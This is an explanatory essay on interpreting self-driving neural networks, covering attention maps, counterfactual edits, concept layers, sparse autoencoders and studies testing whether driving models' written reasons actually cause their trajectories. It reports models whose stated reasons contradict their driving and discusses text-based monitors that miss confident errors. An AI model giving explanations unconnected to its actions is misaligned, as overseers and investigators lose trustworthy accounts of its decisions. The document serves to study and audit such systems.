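An attention map may highlight regions that don't affect the driving decision, because later layers of the network can ignore them. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) explain that attention has to include everything that might matter. A network may attend to roadside bushes because road signs often stand there, and the map would highlight the bushes even if later layers detect no sign and ignore them. Yang and colleagues add that in modern planners with many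 components, internal attention may no longer correspond to particular places in the image.

Kim and Canny therefore filtered the map by altering the image. Their steering network had a 10 by 20 grid of attention weights. They scattered 500 points over the image, with more where attention was high, and grouped nearby points into blobs. Then they blanked out one blob at a time, measured the effect on the steering prediction, and removed blobs that had no effect from the map. They applied this to about 16 hours of driving, mostly on highways in clear daylight.

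There is much less reason to doubt the blobs that the filter keeps, since each one demonstrably affected the output. But the filter can also remove blobs that matter. If a network can steer by either of two lane lines, blanking out either line changes nothing because the other is still there, so the filter deletes both. The first term in Yang and colleagues' formula helps with this case, because either line alone is enough to reproduce the plan.

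*Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) reports that attention maps from CIL++, a strong camera-only model, were far from readable even when the model drove perfectly. The researchers then trained the model to attend to vehicles, pedestrians, signs and lane markings, and got intuitive maps. But maps from a model trained this way will look right whether or not its steering depends on those objects, so they need a test like Kim and Canny's even more than ordinary maps do.

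The same applies to scores based on human labels. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that chooses among four actions and 21 reasons, and scores both against human labels. A high score means that the reasons are plausible, but they could hardly have determined the action, because the part of the network that picks them receives the chosen action as an input.

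### The smallest change that alters the decision

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a decision, but not what about that part mattered. In Tesla's highway clip, a heat map would probably highlight the spinning car whether the network had responded to its brake lights, its odd angle or its likely rebound, because all of these are in the same part of the image.

A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the scene that would have led to a different decision. For a model *f* and an image *x*, the software looks for an altered image *x*′ that minimises the distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) while making *f*(*x*′) the different decision. In a metamorphic test, the tester instead chooses the change and then looks at the output.

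Suppose engineers ran such a search on the Tesla clip and found that switching off the other car's brake lights was enough to stop the Tesla from braking. They would know that the lights were necessary to this decision, and could predict that the Tesla might brake late for a spinning car whose driver wasn't braking. If the lights made no difference but turning the car to face forwards stopped the braking, the angle would be the better explanation. A heat map can only colour what is already in the image, but a counterfactual can also add things. If a car failed to stop for a pedestrian, for example, a search might show that it would have stopped if the pedestrian had been wearing a lighter coat.

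Even in this favourable case, the edit might not distinguish a network that has learned to predict the rebound from one that simply brakes for cars at odd angles, since both could respond to it.

### Unrealistic edits and rival answers

If the software may change any pixel, the smallest change that alters the model's decision is usually a pattern too faint for people to see. These images are called adversarial examples, and people normally use them to attack networks. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and that a counterfactual explains something only if people can interpret the change.

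STEEX (2022) and OCTET (2023), two tools for driving scenes, search among images that a generative network can produce. STEEX keeps the layout of the scene and changes how things in it look, while OCTET can also move objects. Éloi Zablocki, who helped develop both tools, showed in his talk *Explaining vision-based driving models* that a user can restrict the edit to the road or to one yellow car (Zablocki, 2025).

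Realistic images make the explanation readable, but they can hide what the network responded to. If it responded to a faint pattern in the pixels, the generator can't draw that pattern, and the search will return a larger, more sensible-looking change that also alters the decision. Generators also tend to change several things at once. In one of Zablocki's examples, parked cars appeared on both sides of the road, but the buildings also moved closer, the streetlights became more visible, the sky darkened and the dashboard got brighter. The decision changed, but the image alone doesn't show which of these changes was responsible.

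There may also be several equally small changes that would each reverse the decision. Zablocki describes a deliberately flawed network that decides whether a car can turn right but is influenced by obstacles on the left as well as the right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its score is 0.9, minus 0.3 if there are obstacles on the left and 0.3 if there are obstacles on the right, and that it allows the turn above 0.5. With obstacles on both sides, the score is 0.3, so it refuses. Clearing either side raises the score to 0.6, and it allows the turn.

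The network looks sensible if the search happens to clear the right side, but its flaw is obvious if the search clears the left. Both explanations are true, so an engineer who stops after the first can be wrongly reassured. A company could also show an investigator only the reassuring one. The obvious remedy is to ask for several different counterfactuals. In the OCTET study, people who saw such images often found the flaw, while nobody in the group without them did.

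Zablocki classifies counterfactual explanations as faithful and heat maps as unfaithful. That seems fair in one respect, because the model did decide differently on the altered image, and anyone with access to the model can check this. But the reason people then give for the change, such as "it refused because of the parked cars", can still be wrong.

### From one decision to many

Each of these explanations covers one decision. Clearing the left side may make the car turn at one junction but have no effect at the next, and a model that plans ten times a second produces 36,000 trajectories an hour.

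GIFT, a 2024 successor by Zablocki and colleagues, aims to derive a general rule from single cases. It generates many counterfactual images, and a vision-language model lists what changed in each. A language model then proposes possible causes, such as dense traffic in the left lane, a wet road or a bright dashboard. GIFT adds or removes each candidate in other images and measures how often the decision changes, on a scale from 0% for no effect to 100% for a perfect one. For the flawed right-turn network, Zablocki reports three effects of 51%, 45% and 27%. GIFT identified traffic in the left lane as one of the causes.

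The last step is valuable because it tests the proposed rule instead of illustrating it. But it can test only the causes on the list, and a language model will tend to list causes that people have words for.

These examples also use single front-camera images and yes-or-no decisions. Trajectories have no natural boundary between one decision and another, so engineers have to define one, such as whether the car stops before the crossing. For a model that receives several seconds of video from seven cameras, the generator would have to keep each edit consistent across every view and frame. A neural simulator can do some of this, but any flaws in its images then become part of the explanation.

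## The case for letting the model state its reasons

Written reasons can be more specific than heat maps. In a scene like Tesla's highway clip, a vision-language-action model (VLA) can write "brake because the car ahead may bounce back into our lane" before it plans. It can do this for every decision, in words that a passenger, an engineer or a court can read. If these reasons were faithful, they would restore much of what developers lost when they gave up modular systems, and would provide the log of actions and explanations that Atakishiyev and colleagues want for crash investigations.

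The idea is older than VLAs. In 2018 Jinkyu Kim, John Canny and colleagues published BDD-X, a set of driving videos with written explanations of what the driver did. Annotators who had not driven the cars wrote the explanations from the videos, so they could only give the driver's probable reasons. Wayve's LINGO-1 (2023) commented on driving without controlling a car. Its successor, LINGO-2 (2024), produced both the commentary and the driving, which raised the question of whether one influences the other.

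### How NVIDIA trains Alpamayo to give reasons

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) argues that a model should first name the evidence for a decision and then plan a trajectory that depends on it, so that the text improves the driving as well as explaining it. The paper also predicts that readable reasons will allow safety checks while the car is moving.

They found earlier training texts unsuitable. Many were vague, advising caution without naming a manoeuvre, or mentioned irrelevant facts such as sunny weather. Some writers had watched the whole video and cited events that the car could not have seen yet.

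NVIDIA's annotators therefore work in two stages. They first see only the two seconds before a decision and list what might matter, such as a pedestrian or a red light. Then they see the next six seconds and choose the car's decision from a fixed list of seven kinds of speed decision and eight of steering decision. Finally, they write a short explanation that uses only causes from the first stage, plus the route and traffic rules where these apply. People label about a tenth of the 700,000 video segments this way, and models such as GPT-5 label the rest.

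These labels are more rigorous than the earlier ones, but each still records someone's inference about why a human driver acted, so they contain no information about why Alpamayo acts.

Training on explanations improved the driving. On difficult recorded scenes, a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters had an error of 0.87 metres, measured on the best of six trajectories, compared with 0.99 metres for the same model trained without explanations. In 75 difficult scenarios in the AlpaSim simulator, the rate at which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. The rate of close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, which is within the margin of error.

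Imitating the labels did not ensure that text and trajectory agreed, so the researchers added reinforcement learning with a reward for agreement. Software converts the planned trajectory into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and extracts the intended actions from the text. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. For a separate reward, a large reasoning model scores the explanation from 0 to 5 against the reference explanation.

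Before this stage, the small version had an agreement score of 0.62. Rewarding only good explanations raised their average mark from 3.1 to 4.5 but lowered agreement to 0.53, meaning the explanations described the driving less accurately. Developers who judge explanations by how good they sound could miss this decline. When the researchers also rewarded agreement, the average mark stayed at 4.5 and agreement rose to 0.85.

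Agreement is still a weaker property than faithfulness. Suppose Alpamayo outputs "slow down for the pedestrian" but slows down because of branches moving behind the pedestrian. It gets the reward for agreement because the car slows down, and the full reward for its explanation because the reference explanation also mentions the pedestrian. Neither reward depends on whether the pedestrian affected the decision.

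### How the text can reach the trajectory

The text can influence the driving only if it reaches the part of the network that plans the trajectory. In OmniDrive, one of the earlier VLAs, the planner does not receive the reasoning, so nothing the model writes can change the path. AutoVLA, ORION and Alpamayo each connect the two in a different way.

AutoVLA writes its reasoning one text token at a time, then continues in the same way with tokens that each stand for a short movement of the car. Each new token can depend on all the earlier ones, so the movements can depend on the written reasoning.

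ORION answers questions about the scene, the important objects and the right decision. Its language model then condenses the images and all three answers into a planning token, and another network generates the trajectory from that token. The answers can therefore affect the trajectory only through the information the token retains.

Alpamayo's backbone stores intermediate results for the images, the car's recent motion and its own explanation. A second network generates the trajectory. It starts from random accelerations and curvatures and refines them over several steps, using the stored results at each step. It can use the results for the explanation, but it can also use those for the images directly.

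Alpamayo's backbone also learns to predict the trajectory as tokens, and reinforcement learning works through these tokens. But the car follows the trajectory from the second network, which is trained separately. Reinforcement learning may therefore improve the explanation's agreement with the backbone's tokens more than its agreement with the driving.

So each of these models has a route from the text to the trajectory and another that bypasses the text. Researchers have to change the text to find out how much it influences the trajectory. If it had no influence, a carmaker could leave it out and plan three times as fast, since writing the explanation took 70 of the 99 milliseconds that Alpamayo needed for one plan in NVIDIA's benchmark.

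### Training a model without reasons

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, tested the value of reasoning by leaving it out of the training data. They built about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a collection of real drives, with explanations written by GPT-4.1. Each example also had a text description of the car's speed, recent path and route. They trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on different parts of this information and tested each copy on 14 types of scenario, with 200 scenarios of each type. The scores are out of 100, for plans three seconds ahead:

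| What the model had in training and testing | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images, motion and route | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Motion and route only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning only | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The model scored almost as well without the reasoning, but it also scored almost as well with neither the reasoning nor the images, which limits what the experiment can reveal about reasoning. Most cars carry on much as before over three seconds, so a model can score well by extending the car's recent path, even if it can't see the road. Good reasons therefore have little chance to improve the score.

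Song and colleagues also replaced a trained model's stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene, and the closed-loop score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. In another experiment, they kept the images the same but mirrored the description of the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre also switched sides, but in every case they inspected, the stated reasons still supported the original direction. An investigator who trusted those reasons would have misunderstood what the car was doing.

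### A meaningless word and a false pedestrian

Similar scores can come from different trajectories, so later studies compared the trajectories directly. In *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the models' text in the CARLA simulator and kept everything else the same. They first checked their method by taking out each model's own text and putting it back. Alpamayo's trajectories did not change at all and ORION's changed by less than 2 millimetres, so the procedure itself had almost no effect.

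On an empty city street, ORION received a text saying that a pedestrian was blocking the lane and the car had to stop, but it planned to go 0.19 metres further over the next three seconds. When it drove with this text throughout, its average speed rose from 6.5 to 8.2 metres per second.

Another text, which ORION had written just before braking, did shorten its plans by 0.43 metres. The same words in random order shortened them by 0.42 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" until the text was equally long shortened them by 0.82 metres, and repeating it 150 times in each answer shortened them by 3.7 metres. ORION's text therefore affects its driving, but the meaning of the text has little to do with the effect.

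Comparing ORION's text with its actions could not have revealed this. On that measure ORION did better than either version of Alpamayo in the study, presumably because its text and trajectory both respond to the same images. A reward for agreement between text and actions cannot detect the problem either.

Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. On the same street, a sentence about a pedestrian blocking the lane shortened its two-second plans by 0.35 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened them by 0.08 metres. These small changes add up as the car drives. After 5.9 seconds with a sentence about a stationary car, it was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. On an empty suburban road, it got stuck in all four runs, with text that mentioned nonexistent speed bumps and animals. When the researchers replaced this text with a statement that the road was clear,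 it finished all four.

A strong link between a model's text and its driving makes the explanation more informative, but it also means that one hallucinated sentence can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues placed a simulated pedestrian near the kerb and inserted the statement that the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 hit the pedestrian in four out of four runs, and in three out of four when the pedestrian was in the middle of the lane. It never hit a stopped car that filled the lane, and with its own text it stopped every time.

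### Separating meaning from wording

A network may respond to any change in its text, even one that leaves the meaning alone. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, corrected for this by also giving each model a paraphrase of its own text. Their measure is:

effect of an edit = *D*(edited, original) − *D*(paraphrased, original)

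*D* is the average distance between corresponding points on two trajectories. The model plans the original trajectory with its own text, a second with the edited text, and a third with the paraphrased text.

Suppose a model writes "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." If swapping left and right moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres on average, and a paraphrase with the original meaning moves it by 0.2 metres, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.7 metres. These distances are invented, but the researchers did use this edit. For Alpamayo 1.5, the real average effect of rewriting the decision was 0.639 metres, on a set of 349 real driving events. Blanking the cameras moved its trajectories by 3.28 metres, so rewriting the decision had 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

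That does not mean the text accounts for 19% of each decision. A blank image is unlike anything in normal driving, so part of the 3.28 metres may reflect the model's response to an unfamiliar input rather than the cameras' usual influence. *D* also does not measure direction, so a trajectory that moved by 0.64 metres may not have moved the way the new text required.

The comparison between models is more informative. The first three columns give the effect after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase, and all figures are in metres:

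| Model | Text removed | Text replaced with filler | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

ORION's figures come from a different set of real scenes, so small differences between its row and the others mean little. But rewriting its decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it, while removing the text did have an effect. A second team, using real images, therefore found the same thing as Nguyen and colleagues, that ORION needs some text but the stated decision hardly matters. AutoVLA shows the same pattern more weakly.

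Alpamayo 1.5 shows the reverse. Removing its text changed the trajectory barely more than paraphrasing it did, but text stating a wrong decision changed the trajectory much more. This is probably because Alpamayo's own text mostly repeats what the second network already gets from the images, so the text affects the trajectory mainly when it conflicts with them. In ordinary driving, then, the explanation probably doesn't produce the trajectory, even though the model can follow the text.

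### Why the tests of Alpamayo 1.5 disagree

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning text had no measurable influence on its planned trajectory. They used one real scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light, and inserted five texts calling for caution, an emergency stop, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The five planned trajectories stayed close together.

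| Study | Images | Situation | Measure | Effect of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Simulated | Empty roads | Distance planned ahead | 0.35 m shorter over 2 seconds |
| Chembu and colleagues | Real | One junction | Trajectories compared by eye | None visible |
| Manalu and colleagues | Real | Varied events from a set of 349 | Average distance, corrected for wording | 0.64 m |

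The simulated tests probably exaggerate the influence of the text. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real video, so CARLA's images are unfamiliar and may influence it less. An empty road also shows nothing that would contradict a sentence about an obstacle. In a real scene with other traffic, the images give the second network much more information. Nguyen and colleagues treat their effect sizes as upper limits for these models.

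The measures explain some of the remaining difference. An average shift of 0.64 metres would be hard to see on a plot of a trajectory tens of metres long, but a car that obeyed a text calling for an emergency stop would end up visibly far behind the others.

Another result from the same scene raises doubts about the method. When Chembu and colleagues also hid the images and the car's recent motion, the inserted texts still had no effect on Alpamayo 1.5. Judging by the other two studies, the effect should have been stronger without those inputs. Researchers at Uber put the original text back to confirm that nothing changed, but Chembu and colleagues describe no such check, so their inserted text may never have reached the second network. Even if it did, one scene can't outweigh hundreds, and the best current estimate is that the text does influence driving on real roads, but only modestly.

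### Left, right and bends in the road

Manalu and colleagues also ran a test without changing anything. They took scenes in which a model wrote that the car would move left or right, and checked whether the trajectory ended on that side of the car's starting direction. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its text in 66 of 74 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's matched in only 71 of 155, which is no better than chance.

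This looks like strong evidence that Alpamayo contradicts itself, but the researchers describe no correction for bends in the road. At 10 metres per second, a car covers 64 metres in the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo plans. If it simply follows a bend of radius *R*, it moves sideways by about:

64² / (2*R*)

A gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres moves the car 4.1 metres sideways, while a nudge to give a parked truck more room might move it half a metre. If the road bends left, a car that correctly nudges right still ends up about 3.6 metres to the left, and the test counts this as a contradiction. Any bend with a radius of less than about 4 kilometres moves the car further than a half-metre nudge does, and most drivers would call a road with a 4-kilometre radius straight.

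*Alpamayo-R1* defines a nudge as a brief offset to get past an obstacle, so the car may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the trajectory.

AutoVLA's good result on the same set of events doesn't remove the problem, because its stated manoeuvres were probably of a different kind. It committed to a side in about half as many scenes as Alpamayo. On another dataset, the median endpoints of its leftward and rightward trajectories were 7 metres apart, which suggests that many were turns at junctions. A bend in the road can't easily hide a turn, but it could hide the smaller movements in the published Alpamayo examples, which are about nudging past trucks and barriers.

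A better test would measure sideways movement relative to the lane. Researchers could also plan the same scene twice, once with "nudge left" and once with "nudge right", so that the bend affects both trajectories equally. Without either correction, the result of 71 out of 155 shows little about whether Alpamayo does what it writes.

### A reason can be true without being a cause

The best defence of stated reasoning against the experiments above is that a stated reason could be true without influencing the trajectory, just as a speedometer gives the right speed without making the car move. Changing the text shows whether it influences the trajectory, not whether it is true. If a pedestrian causes a model both to slow down and to write "slow down for the pedestrian", the explanation is correct even though deleting it would not change the trajectory.

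The case for letting the model state its reasons is weak for ORION. When a pedestrian was in the lane, 50% to 72% of ORION's texts, depending on the distance, mentioned something that did not exist. Nguyen and colleagues left one phantom car out of this count because ORION reported it so often. The figure for Alpamayo 1.5 was 17% to 19%, in a simulator it had not been trained on.

A more direct check is to remove the stated cause from the images. Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to erase objects that the models had named as reasons (157 for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo R1 and 104 for AutoVLA), then had the models write and plan again. None of the new explanations treated the erased object as still present, which is good evidence that the models' explanations depend on what the cameras show.

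The trajectories did not always change when the stated reasons did. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. When the researchers erased the truck, the model wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed almost the same. At least one of the two explanations must have been wrong about the driving. The researchers give examples of such mismatches but do not report how often they occur.

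Stated reasons are useful even if many are wrong, because each is a specific claim that engineers can test. If the model writes that it is braking for a cyclist, engineers can erase the cyclist from the input and see whether the model still brakes. They should also erase something the model did not mention, such as the branches behind the cyclist, because the model may not name everything that affected its decision.

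### Reasons as a warning signal

A monitor could also use the text without treating it as an explanation. *Alpamayo-R1* lists safety monitoring among the benefits of written reasons. To serve as a warning, the text only has to change in a recognizable way when trouble is likely. For example, Nguyen and colleagues saw Alpamayo's text alternate between turning left and turning right in consecutive steps. If such changes tend to coincide with unreliable trajectories, the car could slow down or request remote assistance when they occur.

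Most of the monitor's alarms could be false. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is unreliable, and the monitor flags 80% of the unreliable plans and 5% of the good ones. Among 100,000 plans, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be genuine. A car making ten plans a second would produce that many plans in less than three hours. Engineers could require several alarms in a row, but the car would then react later.

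A monitor of this kind would also miss confident mistakes, because a model that misreads a scene in the same way at every step produces consistent text. To catch these mistakes, the monitor would have to compare the text with an independent source, such as a separate traffic-light detector. In the Uber tests, ORION gave the wrong colour for 46% of the nearby red lights it mentioned, and such a detector could have exposed many of these errors.

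### Training for faithful reasons

NVIDIA's best reply to the intervention studies is that training can strengthen the link between text and driving. The public version of Alpamayo R1 was not trained with reinforcement learning, but Alpamayo 1.5 was. In the Uber tests, a sentence about a pedestrian shortened Alpamayo R1's plans by only 0.04 metres and Alpamayo 1.5's by 0.35 metres. In the tests by Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 also responded more strongly to every kind of changed decision.

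The improvement may have other causes, though. Manalu and colleagues describe the two versions as differing only in this last stage of training, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger backbone and more training data. Reinforcement learning also does not always help. Song and colleagues found that it did not improve their own model's planning, but they rewarded accurate trajectories and correct formatting, not agreement between text and trajectory.

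Rewarding a model for agreement between its explanations and its trajectories may also weaken its causal reasoning. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions about what causes what in a driving scene. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 37% correctly, while Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the family that Alpamayo's backbone comes from, answered 71%. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward is responsible, because it favours explanations that suit ordinary trajectories. They base this guess on three differently trained models and did not retrain any of them to test it. They also counted answers in the wrong format as errors, which could have lowered Alpamayo's score.

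A more direct approach would be to reward the property that the intervention studies measure. During training, software could erase the stated cause from the scene and reward the model only if both its text and trajectory changed accordingly. It could also erase irrelevant objects and penalise the model if either changed. This would add a lot of work to training, since every example would need edited video and several extra plans. A model might also learn to respond to traces left by the editing software.

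Developers could also get their labels from a source whose reasons they know. Neuro-Symbolic Drive takes them from a planner's execution trace, the record of the steps by which the planner chose its path. If the planner slows down because its rule for pedestrians applies, the label can record that rule, and nobody has to guess what a human driver was thinking. The label is faithful to the planner, but a network trained on it could learn to imitate the planner's explanations and trajectories separately. Engineers would therefore still have to erase the pedestrian from the network's input and check whether it slows down.

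## The case for inspecting at least part of the model

If engineers erase a pedestrian from the input and the car no longer slows down, they have learned one cause of its behaviour in one scene. Supporters of inspection also want to know what happens between the input and the trajectory. A car can behave correctly even when the part that should produce the behaviour has failed, because another part compensates. Engineers who understand the mechanism can also predict behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. If they find that a planner receives no information about cyclists, they can conclude that it will not respond to cyclists in any scene.

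Engineers can benefit from inspecting a network even if they understand only part of it. In the most realistic trial so far, researchers from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional made only the last step of a planner readable.

### How CW-Net works

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) starts with a planner that had learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. For each scene, the planner generates 146 candidate trajectories. An encoder combines each candidate with a summary of the scene into a list of numbers, *z*. A final layer turns *z* into a score for how human-like the trajectory is, and the car follows the highest-scoring one.

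The researchers replaced that final layer with two new ones. The first, a concept classifier *C*, turns *z* into scores for eight or ten named concepts, such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". The second, *R*′, rates the trajectory using only those concept scores:

score of trajectory *i* = *R*′(*C*(*z*ᵢ))

They call the result a Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. Its training gives equal weight to two goals: *C* should match the concept labels of recorded scenes, and *R*′ should favor the trajectory the original planner chose. Everything before *z* stays unchanged.

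CW-Net drove about as well as the original planner, with results that differed by less than 1% on every measure of the nuPlan benchmark. But the original planner was mediocre. It avoided collisions in more than 90% of simulated runs when following a lane or slowing from high speed, but in only 81% when starting from a standstill. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) calls it an earlier experimental version with notable gaps, which CW-Net could help explain.

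### Three surprising stops

The team then put CW-Net in a real car on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel and the concept probabilities on a dashboard display. They made only rough plans for each day and waited for the car to do something unexpected.

The car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver took over, moved the car further from the parked cars and switched self-driving back on. The probability fell and the car drove on.

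At another place, the car always stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But shortly before each stop, the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, though no vehicle was ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with almost the same rise in probability and drop in speed.

In the last case, the driver repeatedly switched on self-driving while approaching a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the team had not configured the planner to receive cyclists as input. The planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and the car had stopped only because a separate backup system brakes when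 a collision is imminent.

A behavioural test of the whole car would have recorded a pass each time, without revealing the defect in the planner. Suppose, for illustration, that the backup fails once in 1,000 encounters and a working planner misses one cyclist in 10,000. If the two fail independently, the car hits one cyclist in 10 million. With a planner that ignores cyclists, it hits one in 1,000. The defective car would still have a 98% chance of passing 20 tests in a row. Testers would need about 3,000 encounters without a collision to show, with 95% confidence, that a car's failure rate was below one in 1,000.

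However, engineers could have found this fault without CW-Net by testing the planner in simulation with the backup switched off, or by logging every time the backup braked. The cyclist case is therefore a very good argument for examining a system's parts separately, and a weaker one for interpreting the inside of a neural network. It also shows why outsiders would want to know how often Waymo's onboard checking layer overrides its driving model.

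### What the concept scores guarantee

In MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, Kenny said that the method's causal faithfulness "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". Because *R*′ receives only the concept scores, those scores must determine which trajectory is chosen, but this doesn't guarantee that each score measures the concept it is named after.

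There are good reasons to doubt the concept names. On scenes held back from training, the concept classifier averaged 54% accuracy, 23% precision and 77% recall. With these figures, a concept present in 100 scenes would be detected correctly in 77 of them and falsely in about 258 others. Yet the car drove as well as before, so the scores probably also carry information that the names don't describe, a problem that researchers who work on concept-based networks call leakage. The scores have to distinguish between 146 trajectories in the same scene, and a label such as "close to cyclist" hardly helps with that. A simple test would be to round every score to yes or no before it reaches *R*′ and check whether the car still drives as well.

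Kenny and colleagues reply that poor accuracy can be informative, since a planner that can't separate a concept from others may behave badly when that concept matters. The cyclist case fits this description. But the classifier's score for detecting cyclists on the held-out scenes was also close to zero, so the display would have shown a low probability for almost any cyclist. The reading was a useful warning about the planner in general, but little evidence about a particular encounter. A low reading can also come from a badly trained classifier attached to a planner that handles cyclists well, so the later analysis had to determine whether the problem was in the classifier or the planner.

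For the stop near the parked cars, the team used an alternative version in which the classifier runs alongside the original final layer and doesn't influence the decision. The classifier's output is therefore an ordinary post-hoc explanation. The driver's experiment of moving the car supports that explanation, but moving the parked cars instead would have been a cleaner test.

Even a perfect concept layer would explain only the last step. In the cone case, engineers learned that the planner had responded as if a stopped vehicle were ahead, but not what in the scene had caused this, because the layers before *z* remain opaque. The concepts also can't explain why a model fails to generate any good trajectory. In a preprint of the same title, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) left out a fourth surprising case because the trajectory generator was at fault.

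This planner received a list of detected objects rather than camera images, which is the most important limit for end-to-end driving. The team used that list to establish that the car had detected the cyclist and the planner had ignored the detection. Kenny and colleagues expect the method to work on end-to-end models and vision-language-action models, which is plausible because those also have a last layer. But an end-to-end model has no object list to compare with the concepts. Adding a concept layer would also require the model's original training data with concept labels, so outsiders could not do it by themselves.

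### How people used the explanations

Kenny and colleagues also ran two online studies, which replace a 120-person study in the preprint. In the first, nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched recordings of the three track cases. They chose a reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do in a changed situation, then watched again with the concepts displayed and answered the same questions. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others gave better answers about the reason or adjusted their confidence appropriately. No control group watched twice without the concepts, so some of the improvement could have come from the second viewing.

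After excluding one person, the second study compared 51 participants who saw the concepts with a control group of 48 who saw only the car's speed and steering. It used 12 videos from public roads in Las Vegas, half of them showing surprising behaviour. On surprising events, the group that saw the concepts did better by 1.29 standard deviations on questions about the car's inputs, 1.00 on questions about its reasons and 0.61 on predictions.

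These are large differences, but a human was driving in these videos while CW-Net ran in the background, because the planner was too experimental for public roads. The researchers then selected moments when the human's driving resembled the planner's behaviour on the track, such as braking for no visible reason. The study is good evidence that people can learn to use a concept display, but because a human was driving, it can't show that the displayed concepts caused the car's behaviour.

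On unsurprising events, the group with explanations scored 0.51 standard deviations worse on questions about the car's reasons. Kenny and colleagues report no significant effect after correcting for multiple comparisons, but without the correction the p-value would be about 0.01. I would want a larger study before concluding that such a display does no harm in ordinary driving.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

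CW-Net can find only the concepts that its designers have named and labelled. Sparse autoencoders look for features without any labels. Researchers record the activity of one layer, a list of *d* numbers *x*, for many scenes. An encoder *E* turns *x* into *m* feature values, and a dictionary *D* turns those values back into an approximation of *x*. Training adjusts both to minimise:

‖*x* − *D* · *E*(*x*)‖²

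At the same time, it allows only a few features to be active at once, or penalises large feature values.

An invented example shows why this second condition matters. Suppose a layer has only two numbers but has to represent three things: a cyclist as (1, 0), a red light as (−0.5, 0.87) and a lorry as (−0.5, −0.87). All three affect the first number, so nobody can interpret it on its own. If the layer's activity is (−0.5, 0.87), the simplest description is "one red light", but "one cyclist, two red lights and one lorry" adds up to the same two numbers. An autoencoder that minimised only the error could produce either description, while one that also limited the number of active features would favour the first.

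This works only if the network represents things as a small number of separate features. An autoencoder can also reproduce a layer's activity very well using features that mean nothing to people, so researchers still have to interpret each feature and test it by intervention.

### What Motzkus and Bernhard found in two planners

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, applied this method to GTRS and iPAD, two end-to-end driving models that score candidate trajectories, using recordings from the NAVSIM benchmark. They placed the autoencoder just before the scoring step, where the model has a separate list of numbers for each candidate. For GTRS they chose 256 features, with up to 64 active at once. A larger set tended to spread information about the car's own speed and direction over many features and risked memorising individual scenes.

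They interpreted the features by looking at the scenes that activated each one most and by grouping features that tended to be active together. One group responded to intersections and lane markings, and another to straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type and colour.

A feature can be active without supporting the chosen trajectory. In one scene, the car could turn left or go straight, and the model chose to go straight. A feature for the yellow markings at left turns was highly active but counted against that trajectory. A list of active features alone would have misrepresented the decision.

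The next step was to connect features to parts of the score. GTRS has separate outputs, called heads, for things like progress, collisions and traffic lights. To measure the effect of feature *i* on head *h*, Motzkus and Bernhard replaced the feature's value with its average and recorded how much the head's output *f*ₕ changed:

effect = average of |*f*ₕ(*z*) − *f*ₕ(*z* with *z*ᵢ set to its average)|

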